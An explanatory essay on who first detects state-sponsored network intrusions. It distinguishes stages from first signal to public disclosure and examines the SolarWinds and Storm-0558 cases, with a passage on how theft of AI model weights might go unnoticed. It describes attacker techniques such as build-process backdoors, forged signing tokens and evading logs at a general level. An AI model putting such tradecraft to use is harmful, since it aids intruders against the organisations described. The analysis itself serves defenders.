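# Who first detects sophisticated state intrusions: governments, vendors or victims

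## What it means to detect an intrusion first

A state intrusion is unauthorised access to computer systems by a government's hackers or by groups working for it. Governments break into foreign networks to read correspondence, to copy designs and personal records, and sometimes to prepare sabotage. They sometimes use outside groups to do this. EuRepoC (2023), the codebook of a European research database of cyber incidents, has a separate category for groups that a state approves, supports or controls but that are not officially part of it.

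The first to notice a sophisticated state intrusion may be the organisation whose systems the hackers entered, a company that supplies it with software or security, or a government agency. Which of them tends to be first matters in practice, because a firm that counts on a warning from its government has less reason to search its own systems, and if the warning never comes, nobody is looking. But "detecting" covers several acts, which different parties can perform months apart, so the answer to who detects first depends on which act is meant.

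### How a state intrusion runs

Network espionage starts with gaining access. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on cases the Google-owned incident-response firm investigated in 2025, lists exploits (techniques or code that take advantage of a software flaw) as the most common way in, at 32%. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving up access, came next at 11%. Both figures cover criminals as well as states, and the two can look much alike at this stage.

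Once inside a network, a spy wants to stay, so the intruder plants a backdoor (a hidden means of returning), collects employees' passwords and moves slowly towards the systems that hold the information it came for. According to Mandiant, the most persistent intruders often prefer legitimate credentials to custom malware and use tools already installed, so that their activity resembles an administrator's. They also favour systems that ordinary security software cannot monitor, such as routers and firewalls at the edge of a network, and hypervisors, the programs that run many virtual computers on one physical machine. From a hypervisor, an intruder can clone a virtual computer's disk without logging in to that computer.

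The intruders then exfiltrate data, which means they copy it out of the victim's systems. The originals stay in place and the systems keep working, so the owner has no reason to look for a problem.

Ransomware crews, unlike spies, eventually have to reveal themselves to their victims, because they lock an organisation's files, or threaten to publish them, and demand money. In the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the target learned of the intrusion from the attackers 44% of the time, detected it without outside help in 41% of cases and heard of it from another outsider in the remaining 15%. Defenders therefore often detect even these intrusions before the ransom note arrives. When they don't, a ransomware victim still finds out from the attackers, whereas an espionage victim may never find out.

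Dwell time puts a number on this. SecurityWeek defines it as the number of days an attacker is present in the victim's environment before detection. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations the median was 14 days; for cyber espionage it was 122. (These are intrusions that somebody eventually found. One that nobody finds has no measured dwell time at all.)

Long dwell times also reduce the evidence available to defenders, who rely on telemetry, the logs and activity records that systems send to those who monitor them. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard retention period for telemetry, and reports an average dwell time of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor. A victim that discovers such an intruder on day 393 has logs going back only to about day 303, so it has no record of the entry or the ten months that followed. Some intruders also clear logs and disguise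 changes to files. An organisation can therefore be certain that someone was inside its systems but unable to work out how they got in or what they took.

### Five stages of becoming known

An intrusion becomes known in stages, and it helps to name them. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) draw much of this distinction in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, their guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, though the terms below are somewhat narrower than theirs.

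A signal is the first trace of the intrusion that someone notices, whether or not they understand it. It might be a login at an odd hour or a server contacting an unfamiliar address. A line in a log is not a signal until someone reads it, and people never read most lines. Nelson and colleagues recommend software that filters potentially harmful events down to a number that people can examine, and they warn that an anomaly may turn out to be harmless.

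Recognition is the point at which someone understands that the trace belongs to a serious intrusion. Nelson and colleagues describe a formal counterpart, in which an organisation declares an incident once events meet criteria it set in advance. But an analyst may recognise the intrusion before any declaration, and an organisation may declare a minor incident, clean one machine and close the case without realising that a spy had a foothold in its network.

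Scoping means working out which other systems and organisations the same intruder has reached. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the most challenging parts of the response, and warn that if it is done badly, the intrusion may continue indefinitely against other targets without the organisation knowing. Scoping is laborious but possible inside a single company, but no single victim can scope a campaign that has hit dozens of organisations, because none of them can read the others' logs.

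Notification here means privately telling a victim that an intruder has breached it. Nelson and colleagues use the word more broadly, for formally informing customers, employees, partners, regulators or others affected. Because the warning can come from a stranger, Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to set up a channel for outside reports and take them seriously. Disclosure means making the intrusion public. It may follow notification by days or years, or never happen.

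The order in which people learn of an intrusion can vary. A newspaper may report it before some of the victims know, and a supplier may warn one customer long before anyone knows how many others were affected.

A hypothetical case shows how much time can pass between the stages. On day 0, a foreign intelligence service enters an engineering firm's network through a flaw in the VPN gateway, the device that lets staff connect from home.

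| Day | What happens | Stage | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | An administrator at the firm sees a 3 a.m. login by an employee who is on leave, resets the password and closes the ticket | Signal | The engineering firm (victim) |
| 130 | The gateway's maker studies anonymous crash reports from its devices and realises that a skilled intruder is exploiting the flaw | Recognition | The gateway's maker (vendor) |
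| 150 | An intelligence agency, alerted by the maker, gets into a server that the intruder uses abroad and lists 31 organisations connected to it | Scoping | The agency (government) |
| 155 | A cloud company that hosts email for all 31 receives the list and telephones each of them | Notification | The cloud company (another vendor) |
| 175 | One of the 31, a listed company, informs its shareholders | Disclosure | The listed company (another victim) |

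The engineering firm has a weak claim to having detected this campaign first. One of its staff saw the trace 90 days before anybody else, but the firm learned that it had a spy in its network only when it got a phone call. The gateway's maker was the first to understand the danger, but it could not have identified any victims. The intelligence agency could identify all of them, but would have had no reason to look without the maker's tip. In the SolarWinds campaign, which became public in December 2020, one organisation likewise saw the first sign and another recognised what it meant.

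Dwell time also depends on which event counts as detection. The engineering firm's dwell time is 40 days if the count ends at the signal, 130 if it ends when somebody recognises the intrusion, and 155 if it ends when the firm finds out. Mandiant sorts its cases by whether an organisation first detected "evidence of malicious activity" internally or heard from outside. On that wording, the firm might count as having detected the intruder itself if investigators find the closed ticket from day 40. Otherwise, it counts as having heard from outside.

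The problem is harder for databases built from public reports, because disclosure may be the only stage their coders can observe. EuRepoC has a field headed "Source incident detection / disclosure", but the field is defined as recording only who disclosed first. In the codebook's example, a victim hires a security company to examine its systems and allows the company to publish the findings, on condition that the victim stays anonymous. Coders enter this as an incident disclosed by the security company. The victim may well have seen the signal first, and may have called in the company for that reason, but the entry does not record this. Coders would enter the invented campaign above as disclosed by a victim, which is accurate for the shareholders' notice but leaves out the gateway's maker and the agency.

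### Three positions from which to see an intrusion

The table uses three labels for the parties: victim, vendor and government. These are best understood as roles that differ in what they allow a party to observe, and one organization can have more than one role.

The victim is the organisation whose systems or data the intruder accessed. It sees its own logs and, unlike any outsider, knows what is normal for the organisation. Only the engineering firm, for example, could know that the employee was on leave. But a victim sees only its own network and has no others to compare it with. Some of its systems, notably edge devices and hypervisors, produce little telemetry, and an intruder with enough access can delete the logs that do exist.

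Here, a vendor is a company that sees other organisations' systems because it supplies their software, cloud service or security. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may detect malicious activity sooner than its customers would, because it can correlate events across all of them. For example, it can notice the same odd login at six companies in a week, when each company would see only its own. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a small case from November 2026. A consultancy that manages routers for others was checking them after a malware outbreak when it found an unrelated, older backdoor on 49 of them, which someone had been installing in batches since September 2025. However, a vendor sees only what its products cover, and it may lack the context to tell an intruder from a customer's own staff working at night.

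A government can see its own networks, as any organisation can, and sometimes the attacker's too. Signals intelligence, which a state collects by intercepting communications or entering foreign networks, can reveal an intruder's tools, its list of targets or the stolen files as they arrive. Victims and vendors have no equivalent. Outsiders can't easily judge how often governments have this access, because agencies keep both their successes and their failures secret. A government's position doesn't let it see inside a private company's systems, so it depends on companies and their vendors to share that information.

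Government agencies are often the victims. In 2023 the US State Department spotted the hackers Microsoft calls Storm-0558 in its own email, as a customer reading its logs. Hackaday relays press reports from November 2026 that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing news and other open sources. If they found it in their own logs, an intelligence service made the discovery without using its intelligence collection. Recording such a case as "the government detected it first" would identify the right institution but mislead readers about the method.

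Vendors become victims too. Nelson and colleagues point out that service providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems and may hold sensitive data, so an intruder who compromises a provider gains the same access. The malware outbreak that prompted the router consultancy's search began this way. GL.iNet, the manufacturer, found that an attacker had exploited a flaw in its remote-management service to install malware on customers' devices, making both the vendor and its customers victims.

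### Model weights, and who would know

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its weights are the numbers that make it up, learned through long, expensive training and then stored as files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model on suitable computers without repeating the training.

Stealing a model's weights requires access to the place where the files are kept, through an intrusion or an insider's help. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, copies abilities without taking the weights. It can be done with queries that the developer's own service receives and answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) covers a warning from US agencies about distillation by Chinese AI companies.

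As of November 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, so any account of how such a theft would be discovered has to rely on comparable cases. Alper wrote in a Reuters dispatch, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights from anyone. Intruders have certainly been able to reach lesser models, however. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* relays a Bloomberg report on two breaches at a company that runs AI models for other businesses. In the earlier breach, attackers reached some customers' partly built models. In the later one, they entered through an outside cloud provider that hosts the company's servers. The report does not attribute either breach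 to a state. It shows that the victim of a model theft may be hard to identify, because a customer, the company running its model and that company's cloud host can all have a share in the same files.

It is especially hard to say who would know if model weights were stolen, because the theft need not have any visible consequence. Copying a file leaves the original intact, and a state that wanted only to use the model or learn from it could run it on its own computers and never release anything that outsiders might recognise. The evidence would be in the developer's records of who read the files, a cloud host's records of outgoing traffic, and the thief's own network.

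The developer's records help reveal an intrusion only if improper access can be distinguished from legitimate access. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who described concerns that some OpenAI staff had raised internally. Those staff argued that lax controls could let outsiders, including foreign governments, obtain sensitive information about the company's technology relatively easily. For example, anyone at OpenAI with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. The company replied that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states. The complaint concerned technical information in general and does not establish how OpenAI guards its weights. But the more people who are allowed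 to open a file for their work, the harder it is to detect an intruder using one of their accounts.

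## SolarWinds: who saw the intrusion and who understood it

Intruders were also hard to tell from legitimate users in the SolarWinds campaign, an espionage operation that came to light in December 2020. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer networks. Hackers planted a backdoor in Orion's updates, used it to enter selected customers' networks, and then logged in there as employees. They got into at least nine US federal agencies and dozens of companies, according to Fortune (2021). The US and British governments attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, as MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* notes. Russia has denied any role.

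Several organisations, including part of the US Justice Department, had already seen traces of the SolarWinds intruders when FireEye, a security firm that then owned Mandiant, discovered and exposed the campaign. The usual account, that a private company caught what the government had missed, leaves out these earlier sightings.

### How the backdoor reached 18,000 customers

Much of the detail about what happened inside SolarWinds comes from the *Amended Complaint* (2024) by the SEC, the US securities regulator, which accused the company of misleading investors about its security. These are one side's allegations, and the court ruled against the SEC on much of the case in July 2024, but the complaint quotes internal messages and sworn testimony at length.

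The SEC dates the earliest confirmed entry to January 2019, when the intruders connected to SolarWinds' VPN using stolen credentials and a device the company did not manage. They then disabled antivirus software and copied computer code and customer information without triggering an alert. Between December 2019 and December 2020, they also took about 7 million emails from more than 70 employees, some of whom worked in security.

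Next the intruders tampered with the build process, the automated steps that turn source code into a finished product. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, explained that they had not changed the source code. A programmer reviewing that code would therefore have found nothing wrong. In autumn 2019 (October according to Mandia, November according to the SEC), the intruders rehearsed by inserting harmless code to see whether it would reach the finished product. In February 2020 they began inserting the real backdoor, and SolarWinds released the affected versions between March and June.

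Customers had little reason to hesitate before installing the update. WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* quotes its release notes, which listed bug fixes and better performance. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* reports that the component containing the backdoor carried SolarWinds' digital signature. A digital signature lets a computer check who published software and whether anyone has altered it since it was signed. The signature was genuine because the intruders had altered the software before SolarWinds signed it.

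About 18,000 customers received a compromised version of SolarWinds' software, but the intruders went further into only about 100 of them. Mandia compared the first step to cracking open a window and the second to entering the house to rob it. The intruders stole the keys and tokens that a network uses to verify identities, which let them log in as employees and get past two-factor authentication. They then read email and documents, and went on to take other material that varied by victim but was often source code.

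This selectiveness made the intruders harder to catch. Most of the 18,000 had a backdoor that nobody was using, so they had no stolen files or strange logins to find. Even where the intruders did act, they did so sparingly. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* relays Mandia's account that at his own company they might be active for three hours one day and then not return for a week.

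### The early signals

Volexity, a firm that investigates breaches, encountered the intruders before the backdoor existed. Vumetric's *US think tank breached three times in a row by SolarWinds hackers* (2020) summarises Volexity's work for a US think tank. The same group, which Volexity named Dark Halo, broke into the think tank three times between late 2019 and July 2020. In one of the attacks, the hackers used a newly disclosed flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server to get around multi-factor authentication.

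SolarWinds did not ship the backdoor until March 2020, so the earliest of these break-ins must have begun some other way. Volexity knew that its client had a persistent intruder, but only later connected the intrusion to the wider campaign. In *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020), published the day after FireEye exposed the backdoor, Volexity wrote that it had "subsequently" been able to tie the campaign to incidents it had already worked on.

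The first known sign of the backdoor itself came from the US Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases. It installed Orion on a trial basis in May 2020 and noticed the software contacting websites for no apparent reason. In June it reported this to SolarWinds and asked the company to investigate. (The SEC calls the customer "U.S. Government Agency A", but Holland & Knight's *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority* (2024) identifies it.)

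SolarWinds came close to finding the backdoor. According to the SEC, its staff traced the traffic to Orion's BusinessLayer component and found that the software was trying to send out information about the network it was on. They also found that the attackers had been studying Orion since at least mid-2019 and were imitating SolarWinds' communication protocols to disguise their traffic. Six months later, FireEye found the backdoor in a file named SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll.

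SolarWinds was looking in the right place in June 2020 but did not find the cause. Its head of security later testified that the traffic had appeared to come from additional software on the customer's machine. In July 2020 he considered that either an attacker had already been in the customer's system or attackers were examining Orion for ways to use it in something larger. The second explanation was close to the truth, but neither, as he stated it, included the possibility that SolarWinds had shipped the malicious code itself.

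Some of his colleagues worried about other customers. On 18 June an employee asked in a chat whether anyone knew of similar incidents, and wrote that they feared "there are other cases like this but unnoticed". A member of the security team shared the concern. Even so, SolarWinds scored the incident 0 out of 3. Its own plan called for at least a 2 when a customer reported a compromise to which other customers were also susceptible. A 2 would have required staff to tell the chief executive, and nobody did.

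According to the SEC, Palo Alto Networks, a security company that used Orion, reported an attack involving the software in October 2020, and SolarWinds staff noticed that it closely resembled the Trustee Program's case. When Palo Alto asked whether SolarWinds had seen similar activity before, the SEC says, a SolarWinds employee said no, then messaged a colleague, "[W]ell I just lied." In a January 2021 filing that Holland & Knight describe, SolarWinds itself acknowledged that it had identified two earlier customer incidents that it believed were related to the campaign.

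The SEC also lists as warnings a series of attacks in the first half of 2020 on at least nine companies that used SolarWinds products to manage other firms' computers. In every case, the attackers had the correct credentials at the first attempt. SolarWinds suspected a leak from its own systems but could not confirm one. These attacks are weaker evidence than the reports from the two Orion customers, because criminals may have been responsible for some or all of them. Some involved ransomware, which a spy trying to stay hidden would be unlikely to use.

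The Justice Department's part became widely known only later. Techzine's *Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020*, summarising an investigation by WIRED, reports that the department had previously said it learned of the hack on 24 December 2020. The two dates are compatible if the department saw the traffic in May but did not recognise it as the hack until December. Techzine suggests that the department was trying to hide an embarrassing fact, and it may be right, but it also notes that the department seems not to have understood what the traffic meant.

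### How FireEye traced its own breach to Orion

In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) told two House committees that FireEye's discovery began in late November 2020, when a security alert showed an employee's account registering a second phone to receive login codes. Employees often register new phones, particularly when a popular model comes out, so the alert would have been easy to dismiss. FireEye's staff asked the employee, who had not registered a new device, which meant someone else was using the account.

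Months passed before anyone understood why a server at the Trustee Program was contacting an unfamiliar website, a signal no one could check just by asking a person. FireEye could learn most of what its own signal meant by asking one question, because the signal concerned a person who could confirm or deny it.

FireEye then put about 100 people on the investigation. It already had monitoring tools across its network and a catalogue of technical traces from the thousands of intrusions it had investigated over 17 years. Investigators compared the new evidence with this catalogue and concluded early on that a foreign intelligence service was probably responsible. The intruders had targeted particular people and information, as if working from a list, and had combined techniques in a way that neither FireEye nor its partners had seen before.

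On 8 December FireEye announced that a highly sophisticated attacker, probably a state, had breached it and accessed the tools it used to test customers' defences. It published more than 500 countermeasures in case someone used those tools. But FireEye still did not know how the intruders had got in and had not publicly linked its breach to any other, and nobody had yet recognised that it was part of a campaign.

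Investigators had used up almost every lead on the entry point before they took apart the SolarWinds software. It ran on the server where they had found the earliest trace of the intruders, but Mandia called a trusted update from an established supplier "the last place you'd look". Investigators had to decompile the software, which means turning a finished program back into code a person can analyse. Mandia told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the update held 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and that the work involved more than a million lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor follows. The update contained the backdoor, which FireEye named SUNBURST.

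FireEye notified SolarWinds' chief executive on 12 December and gave the malicious code to the company's head of security. The SEC alleges that the head of security immediately recognised the weakness attackers had used against the Trustee Program and Palo Alto. On 13 December FireEye published its findings, with technical clues that any organisation could use to search its own systems. SolarWinds informed its investors the next day. FireEye also worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, an internet domain company, to activate a "kill switch" it had found in SUNBURST. The switch stopped the backdoor from operating but could not remove intruders who had already used it to enter a network and set up other means of access.

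### Who was first at each stage

Set out by stage, the chronology gives several answers to the question of who detected the SolarWinds campaign.

| Party | Date | Stage reached | What it lacked for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volexity, working for a think tank | Late 2019 to July 2020 | Recognition of an intruder at one victim | A link to the wider campaign |
| US Trustee Program (Justice Department) | May to June 2020 | Signal of the backdoor | An explanation for Orion's traffic |
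| SolarWinds | June to October 2020 | Signal, and suspicion of a wider attack | The malicious code |
| Palo Alto Networks | October 2020 | Signal of the wider campaign | Knowledge that another customer had reported the same |
| FireEye | Late November to 8 December 2020 | Recognition and disclosure of its own breach | The intruders' way in |
| FireEye | 12 to 13 December 2020 | Recognition and disclosure of the campaign; notification of SolarWinds | A view of other victims' networks |
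| Microsoft | By February 2021 | Scoping: about 60 victims | A view of servers outside its cloud |
| US government | By February 2021 | Scoping: about 100 victims | A full record of what the intruders did |

A government agency had the first known signal of the backdoor, but a private company was the first to recognise the campaign and disclose it. Fortune's statement that a private company, not the government, detected the hackers is therefore true only if "detected" means recognising the campaign rather than having the first signal of the backdoor.

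The Trustee Program was a customer trying out a product when it noticed something odd on its own network, as any company might have done, so its early sighting is little evidence of the government's special powers. None of the early signals described here came from the US intelligence agencies, which the law restricts from watching servers inside the country. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in February 2021 that neither the government's "multibillion-dollar" cybersecurity enterprise nor anyone else had detected the hack before FireEye did. His committee had questioned officials about it in a closed hearing seven weeks earlier. His statement is some evidence that the agencies had not known and kept quiet, because he was better placed than most to hear of it if they had, though he may not have known everything and evidently did not count what the Trustee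 Program saw.

FireEye is just as hard to classify, because it is a vendor that found the campaign on its own network. Its specialists and its catalogue of past cases came from its business as a vendor. As a victim, it also had full access to its own records and a strong motive to keep going after the obvious leads ran out, which a count crediting vendors would leave out. Crediting victims instead would overstate what an ordinary victim can do, since few organisations could put 100 experienced investigators on one problem.

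Mandia told the House committees that the breached organisations had "no idea" until law enforcement or a business partner, such as FireEye or Microsoft, notified them. This seems fair as a general description, but the Trustee Program and Palo Alto had both noticed something themselves.

Determining the extent of the intrusion required a wider view than FireEye had. Microsoft could see the intruders when they used stolen identities in its cloud services, and it counted about 60 victims that way. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the company could not see the attack while it remained on customers' own servers. The government, which could draw on reports from several sources, knew of about 100 victims. Smith said that only the attacker knew the whole story, and neither count necessarily includes every victim. Investigators found some who did not use SolarWinds software at all,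 and CISA (2020), the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, warned within days that it was investigating other ways the intruders might have gained access.

### Whether pooling the signals would have exposed it sooner

At the same hearing, Smith complained that information about attacks was held separately by different companies and parts of government. He wanted a law requiring companies to report attacks. Mandia proposed a confidential scheme like the one in US aviation, where pilots and controllers can report safety problems without fear of punishment. Both were arguing that someone who could see all the information together would have understood it earlier.

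An investigator at a single victim has to consider every possible way in, and will probably leave trusted software until last, as FireEye did. Two victims can look for what they have in common. The Trustee Program and Palo Alto had each seen suspicious activity connected with Orion, so comparing notes would have quickly pointed them to it. They would then have had reason to begin the laborious work of taking Orion apart before exhausting every other lead.

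The pattern may stand out only because everyone now knows what to look for. In 2020 these signals were mixed in with many others. FireEye alone responded to more than 1,000 breaches that year, and an internal SolarWinds form from September recorded that engineers could not keep up with the security problems people were finding. The relevant cases also looked different from one another. The think tank had an intruder in its email, at least once by way of an Exchange flaw, while the Trustee Program had a server contacting strange websites. Senator Marco Rubio noted at the hearing that the intruders took care to use different infrastructure for each victim, so a shared database that searched for matching addresses might not have connected these reports.

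The objection is persuasive for Volexity's case but much weaker for the two reports that mentioned Orion, because SolarWinds employees made the connection at the time. In June they worried about unnoticed cases, and in October they saw that the second report resembled the first. This evidence still calls for some caution, since the SEC chose the messages from a much larger body of correspondence to support its case, and a worry expressed in a chat falls well short of a finding. Still, the employees suspected the right thing months before anyone could have had the benefit of hindsight.

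October was also a rough test of pooling signals. SolarWinds had both reports and its staff noticed the similarity, but they still did not find the backdoor. Pooling achieves little if the organisation that holds the signals lacks the people or the will to follow them up. SolarWinds also had more to lose than anyone from finding the backdoor. Its share price fell by more than 16% on the day it announced the compromise and by about 35% by the end of the month. Mandia listed lawsuits and falling share prices among the reasons companies keep quiet, and a sharing scheme that depends on the supplier of the flawed product to raise the alarm faces the same problem.

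Palo Alto would have been a better recipient. It was a security company investigating an attack on itself, as FireEye would be a month later. If SolarWinds had answered its question truthfully, Palo Alto would have learned that another customer had reported the same kind of activity in June and that SolarWinds had been unable to explain it. Palo Alto might then have examined Orion's code closely in October or November. Nobody can know whether it would have found the backdoor, but it would have had a real chance.

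Earlier sharing could plausibly have spared some victims and shortened the theft at others, but the possible gain was also limited. Exposure in June would have come about six months before FireEye's announcement, and exposure in October about two. By June, the first compromised updates had been circulating for some three months, and the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for well over a year. They were also copying the email of its security staff, so they might have learned of an investigation conducted over email and withdrawn before anyone found the code. By October, when there were two Orion reports to compare, the intruders had had seven months to use the backdoor.

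## When victims detect the intrusion themselves

FireEye exposed the SolarWinds campaign because its staff followed up a minor oddity on their own network. The US State Department also detected an intrusion itself in June 2023, when its security team noticed an unfamiliar application reading the department's email. The intruders were Storm-0558, a group with ties to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of officials and private-sector experts, spoke to 20 organisations, including Microsoft, the affected departments and the National Security Agency (NSA).

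### How the intruders forged their way in

When someone signs in to an online mailbox, the provider's identity system checks who they are and issues a token, a piece of data that the mail system accepts in place of a password. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail system checks the signature. Anyone who obtains the key can make a valid token for any user the key covers, without that user's password or phone.

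Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The key should have been useless against a government department by 2023, because it was meant only for consumer accounts and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them at all after a major cloud outage linked to that process. Staff received no automatic alert that an old key was still active.

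The barrier between consumer and business accounts failed because of a programming mistake. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company began publishing information about both kinds of key in a shared list in 2018, and updated its mail systems to use that list in 2022. The developers wrongly assumed that a software library would check whether a key was valid for the type of account. The stolen key could therefore open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

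### The alert called Big Yellow Taxi

Exchange Online can log an event called MailItemsAccessed whenever a user opens items in a mailbox, whatever program they use. Each entry identifies the application that read the items. The State Department's security staff had used these entries to work out which applications normally read the department's mail, and had written a rule, known internally as Big Yellow Taxi, that alerted them to departures from that pattern.

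A forged token let the intruders pass as legitimate users, but the application they used did not normally read the department's mail. CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) explains that this mismatch made the activity suspicious, and that the agencies knew of no other audit log that would have revealed it. CISA later reproduced the technique as far as it could without the stolen key, and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries.

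The State Department's security team detected anomalies on Thursday 15 June, and its Big Yellow Taxi rule raised several alerts on Friday. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The team rated the matter moderate but investigated anyway, and contacted Microsoft the same day. By Monday 19 June, after working through the holiday weekend with Microsoft and other agencies, the department had confirmed that an intruder had accessed six accounts. Some belonged to people supporting Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing.

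The State Department told the FBI that the intruders had accessed its mailboxes between 13 and 20 June. If the first date is right, the department noticed them within two or three days. The intruders entered the Commerce Department's email on 6 June, but Commerce did not know until Microsoft called on 23 June.

Microsoft took longer to understand the intrusion because it first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised someone's device. On 26 June its investigators found that the intruders were using tokens that Microsoft's identity system had never issued, signed with a consumer key that should not have worked on business accounts. Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating and drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key had got out. The State Department could see from its logs that the wrong application was reading its mail, but it could not have discovered the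 forged tokens because only Microsoft could examine the system that issued tokens.

Only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims, too. After it revoked the key, its systems stopped signing anything with it, so anyone still trying to use it had to be an intruder, and investigators could reliably search for those attempts. They found 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China and Congressman Don Bacon. The intruders could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

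Six weeks may be an underestimate. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days. When examined in mid-June, those logs would reach back only to mid-May.

### What Microsoft missed

The Board criticised Microsoft for failing to detect the theft of its "cryptographic crown jewels" and relying on a customer to notice. The State Department had to judge whether an unusual application was suspicious, but Microsoft could have made a much more certain check. It could have recorded every token it issued and rejected any that was missing from the record, or put hidden data in its tokens so that forgeries stood out. The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion by itself if it had looked for tokens that did not match its own way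 of generating them. The Board made this judgement with hindsight, but at least one major cloud provider was already using each of the practices it recommended.

Nobody noticed the theft of the key itself. In September 2023 Microsoft announced a likely explanation: a system had crashed in April 2021, a snapshot of its memory had accidentally included the key, and Storm-0558 had found the snapshot through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft soon realised that it had no such snapshot and told the Board so in November, but did not correct its public statement until March 2024. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left its secure environment through operational errors. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged that the snapshot theory had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible". Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report on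 its security reforms, still refers only to the methods the company "suspects" the intruders used.

The engineer's account is a real but weak lead on how the key was stolen. The engineer joined Microsoft when it bought Affirmed Networks in 2020, and Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then issued credentials that let the device onto its corporate network, where the intruders were active between April and August 2021. Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting that intrusion to the stolen key. It suspects a link mainly because it knows of no other time the group was inside its network.

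By 2023 Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have settled the question, because its retention policies had not required it to keep them. The Board recommended that cloud providers keep records of access to a signing key while the key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. For a key created in 2016 and still working in 2023, that would have meant at least seven years of records. Without them, Microsoft learned of the theft only because the thieves used the key against a customer that was monitoring its mail.

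### What the other victims could have seen

The State Department had MailItemsAccessed records because it paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, a government package that included enhanced logging. Few, if any, of the other victims had it, and Commerce did not. When Commerce asked for its logs, Microsoft switched on enhanced logging, but this recorded only what happened from then on. Microsoft also supplied parts of Commerce's other audit logs and some internet addresses to search for, but these weren't enough for a complete assessment. Microsoft first told Commerce that the intruders had accessed its data on 21 June, but later logs showed that the access began on 6 June.

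Victims in Britain also lacked enhanced logs, so the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence agency, could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. Microsoft's initial advice also led the agency to suspect, wrongly, that the intruders were stealing tokens from iPhones and similar devices, so it spent the first two days collecting as many as it could.

The owners of personal accounts had even less information. Microsoft warned them by text, email and pop-up message, but some recipients told the FBI that they had ignored the warnings as possible spam. Bacon received an email prompting him to change his password and thought it looked fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link, but learned of the intrusion only when the FBI contacted him a month later.

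The Board doubted that the other organisations would have caught Storm-0558 if they had bought the better licence. It heard that few organisations analysed the MailItemsAccessed log in detail because the log is very large, and that smaller organisations would find the work difficult. This case cannot settle the question, because hardly any of the victims had the log. There is strong evidence that the State Department needed these records to detect the intrusion. The Board's view that the department also needed people who knew what to do with them is plausible, but it is a judgement.

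Dark Reading's *Microsoft Relents, Offers Free Critical Logging to All 365 Customers* describes complaints that Microsoft was charging customers a "logging tax". In July 2023 the company announced that it would change its policy, and it then moved MailItemsAccessed and about 30 other types of record into its standard licence. In October it began extending the default retention period for standard customers from 90 to 180 days. In early 2024 CISA announced that the expanded logs would be available to every federal agency using Microsoft's audit service, whatever its licence.

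These changes removed the obstacle that had left Commerce without the logs it needed. They help less against an intruder who stays for a year, and organisations still need staff to read the records. The State Department's Big Yellow Taxi alert drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. CISA and Microsoft have produced a playbook explaining how to use the new logs, but every organisation still has to learn which applications normally read its mail.

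### A government department acting as a customer

The State Department belongs with the victims because it found Storm-0558 by reading the records of its own mail in a commercial service. A bank with the same licence and equally capable staff could have done the same. US officials told Fortune (2023) that the department had discovered the intrusion, so some counts of detections might credit the government. A count based on public disclosure would more likely credit Microsoft, which announced the intrusion on 11 July.

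After the State Department raised the alarm, the NSA joined the response and the FBI shared what it knew about the group and its methods. CISA staff were already at the department looking for intruders as part of a routine engagement, but the Board attributes the discovery to the department's own alerts.

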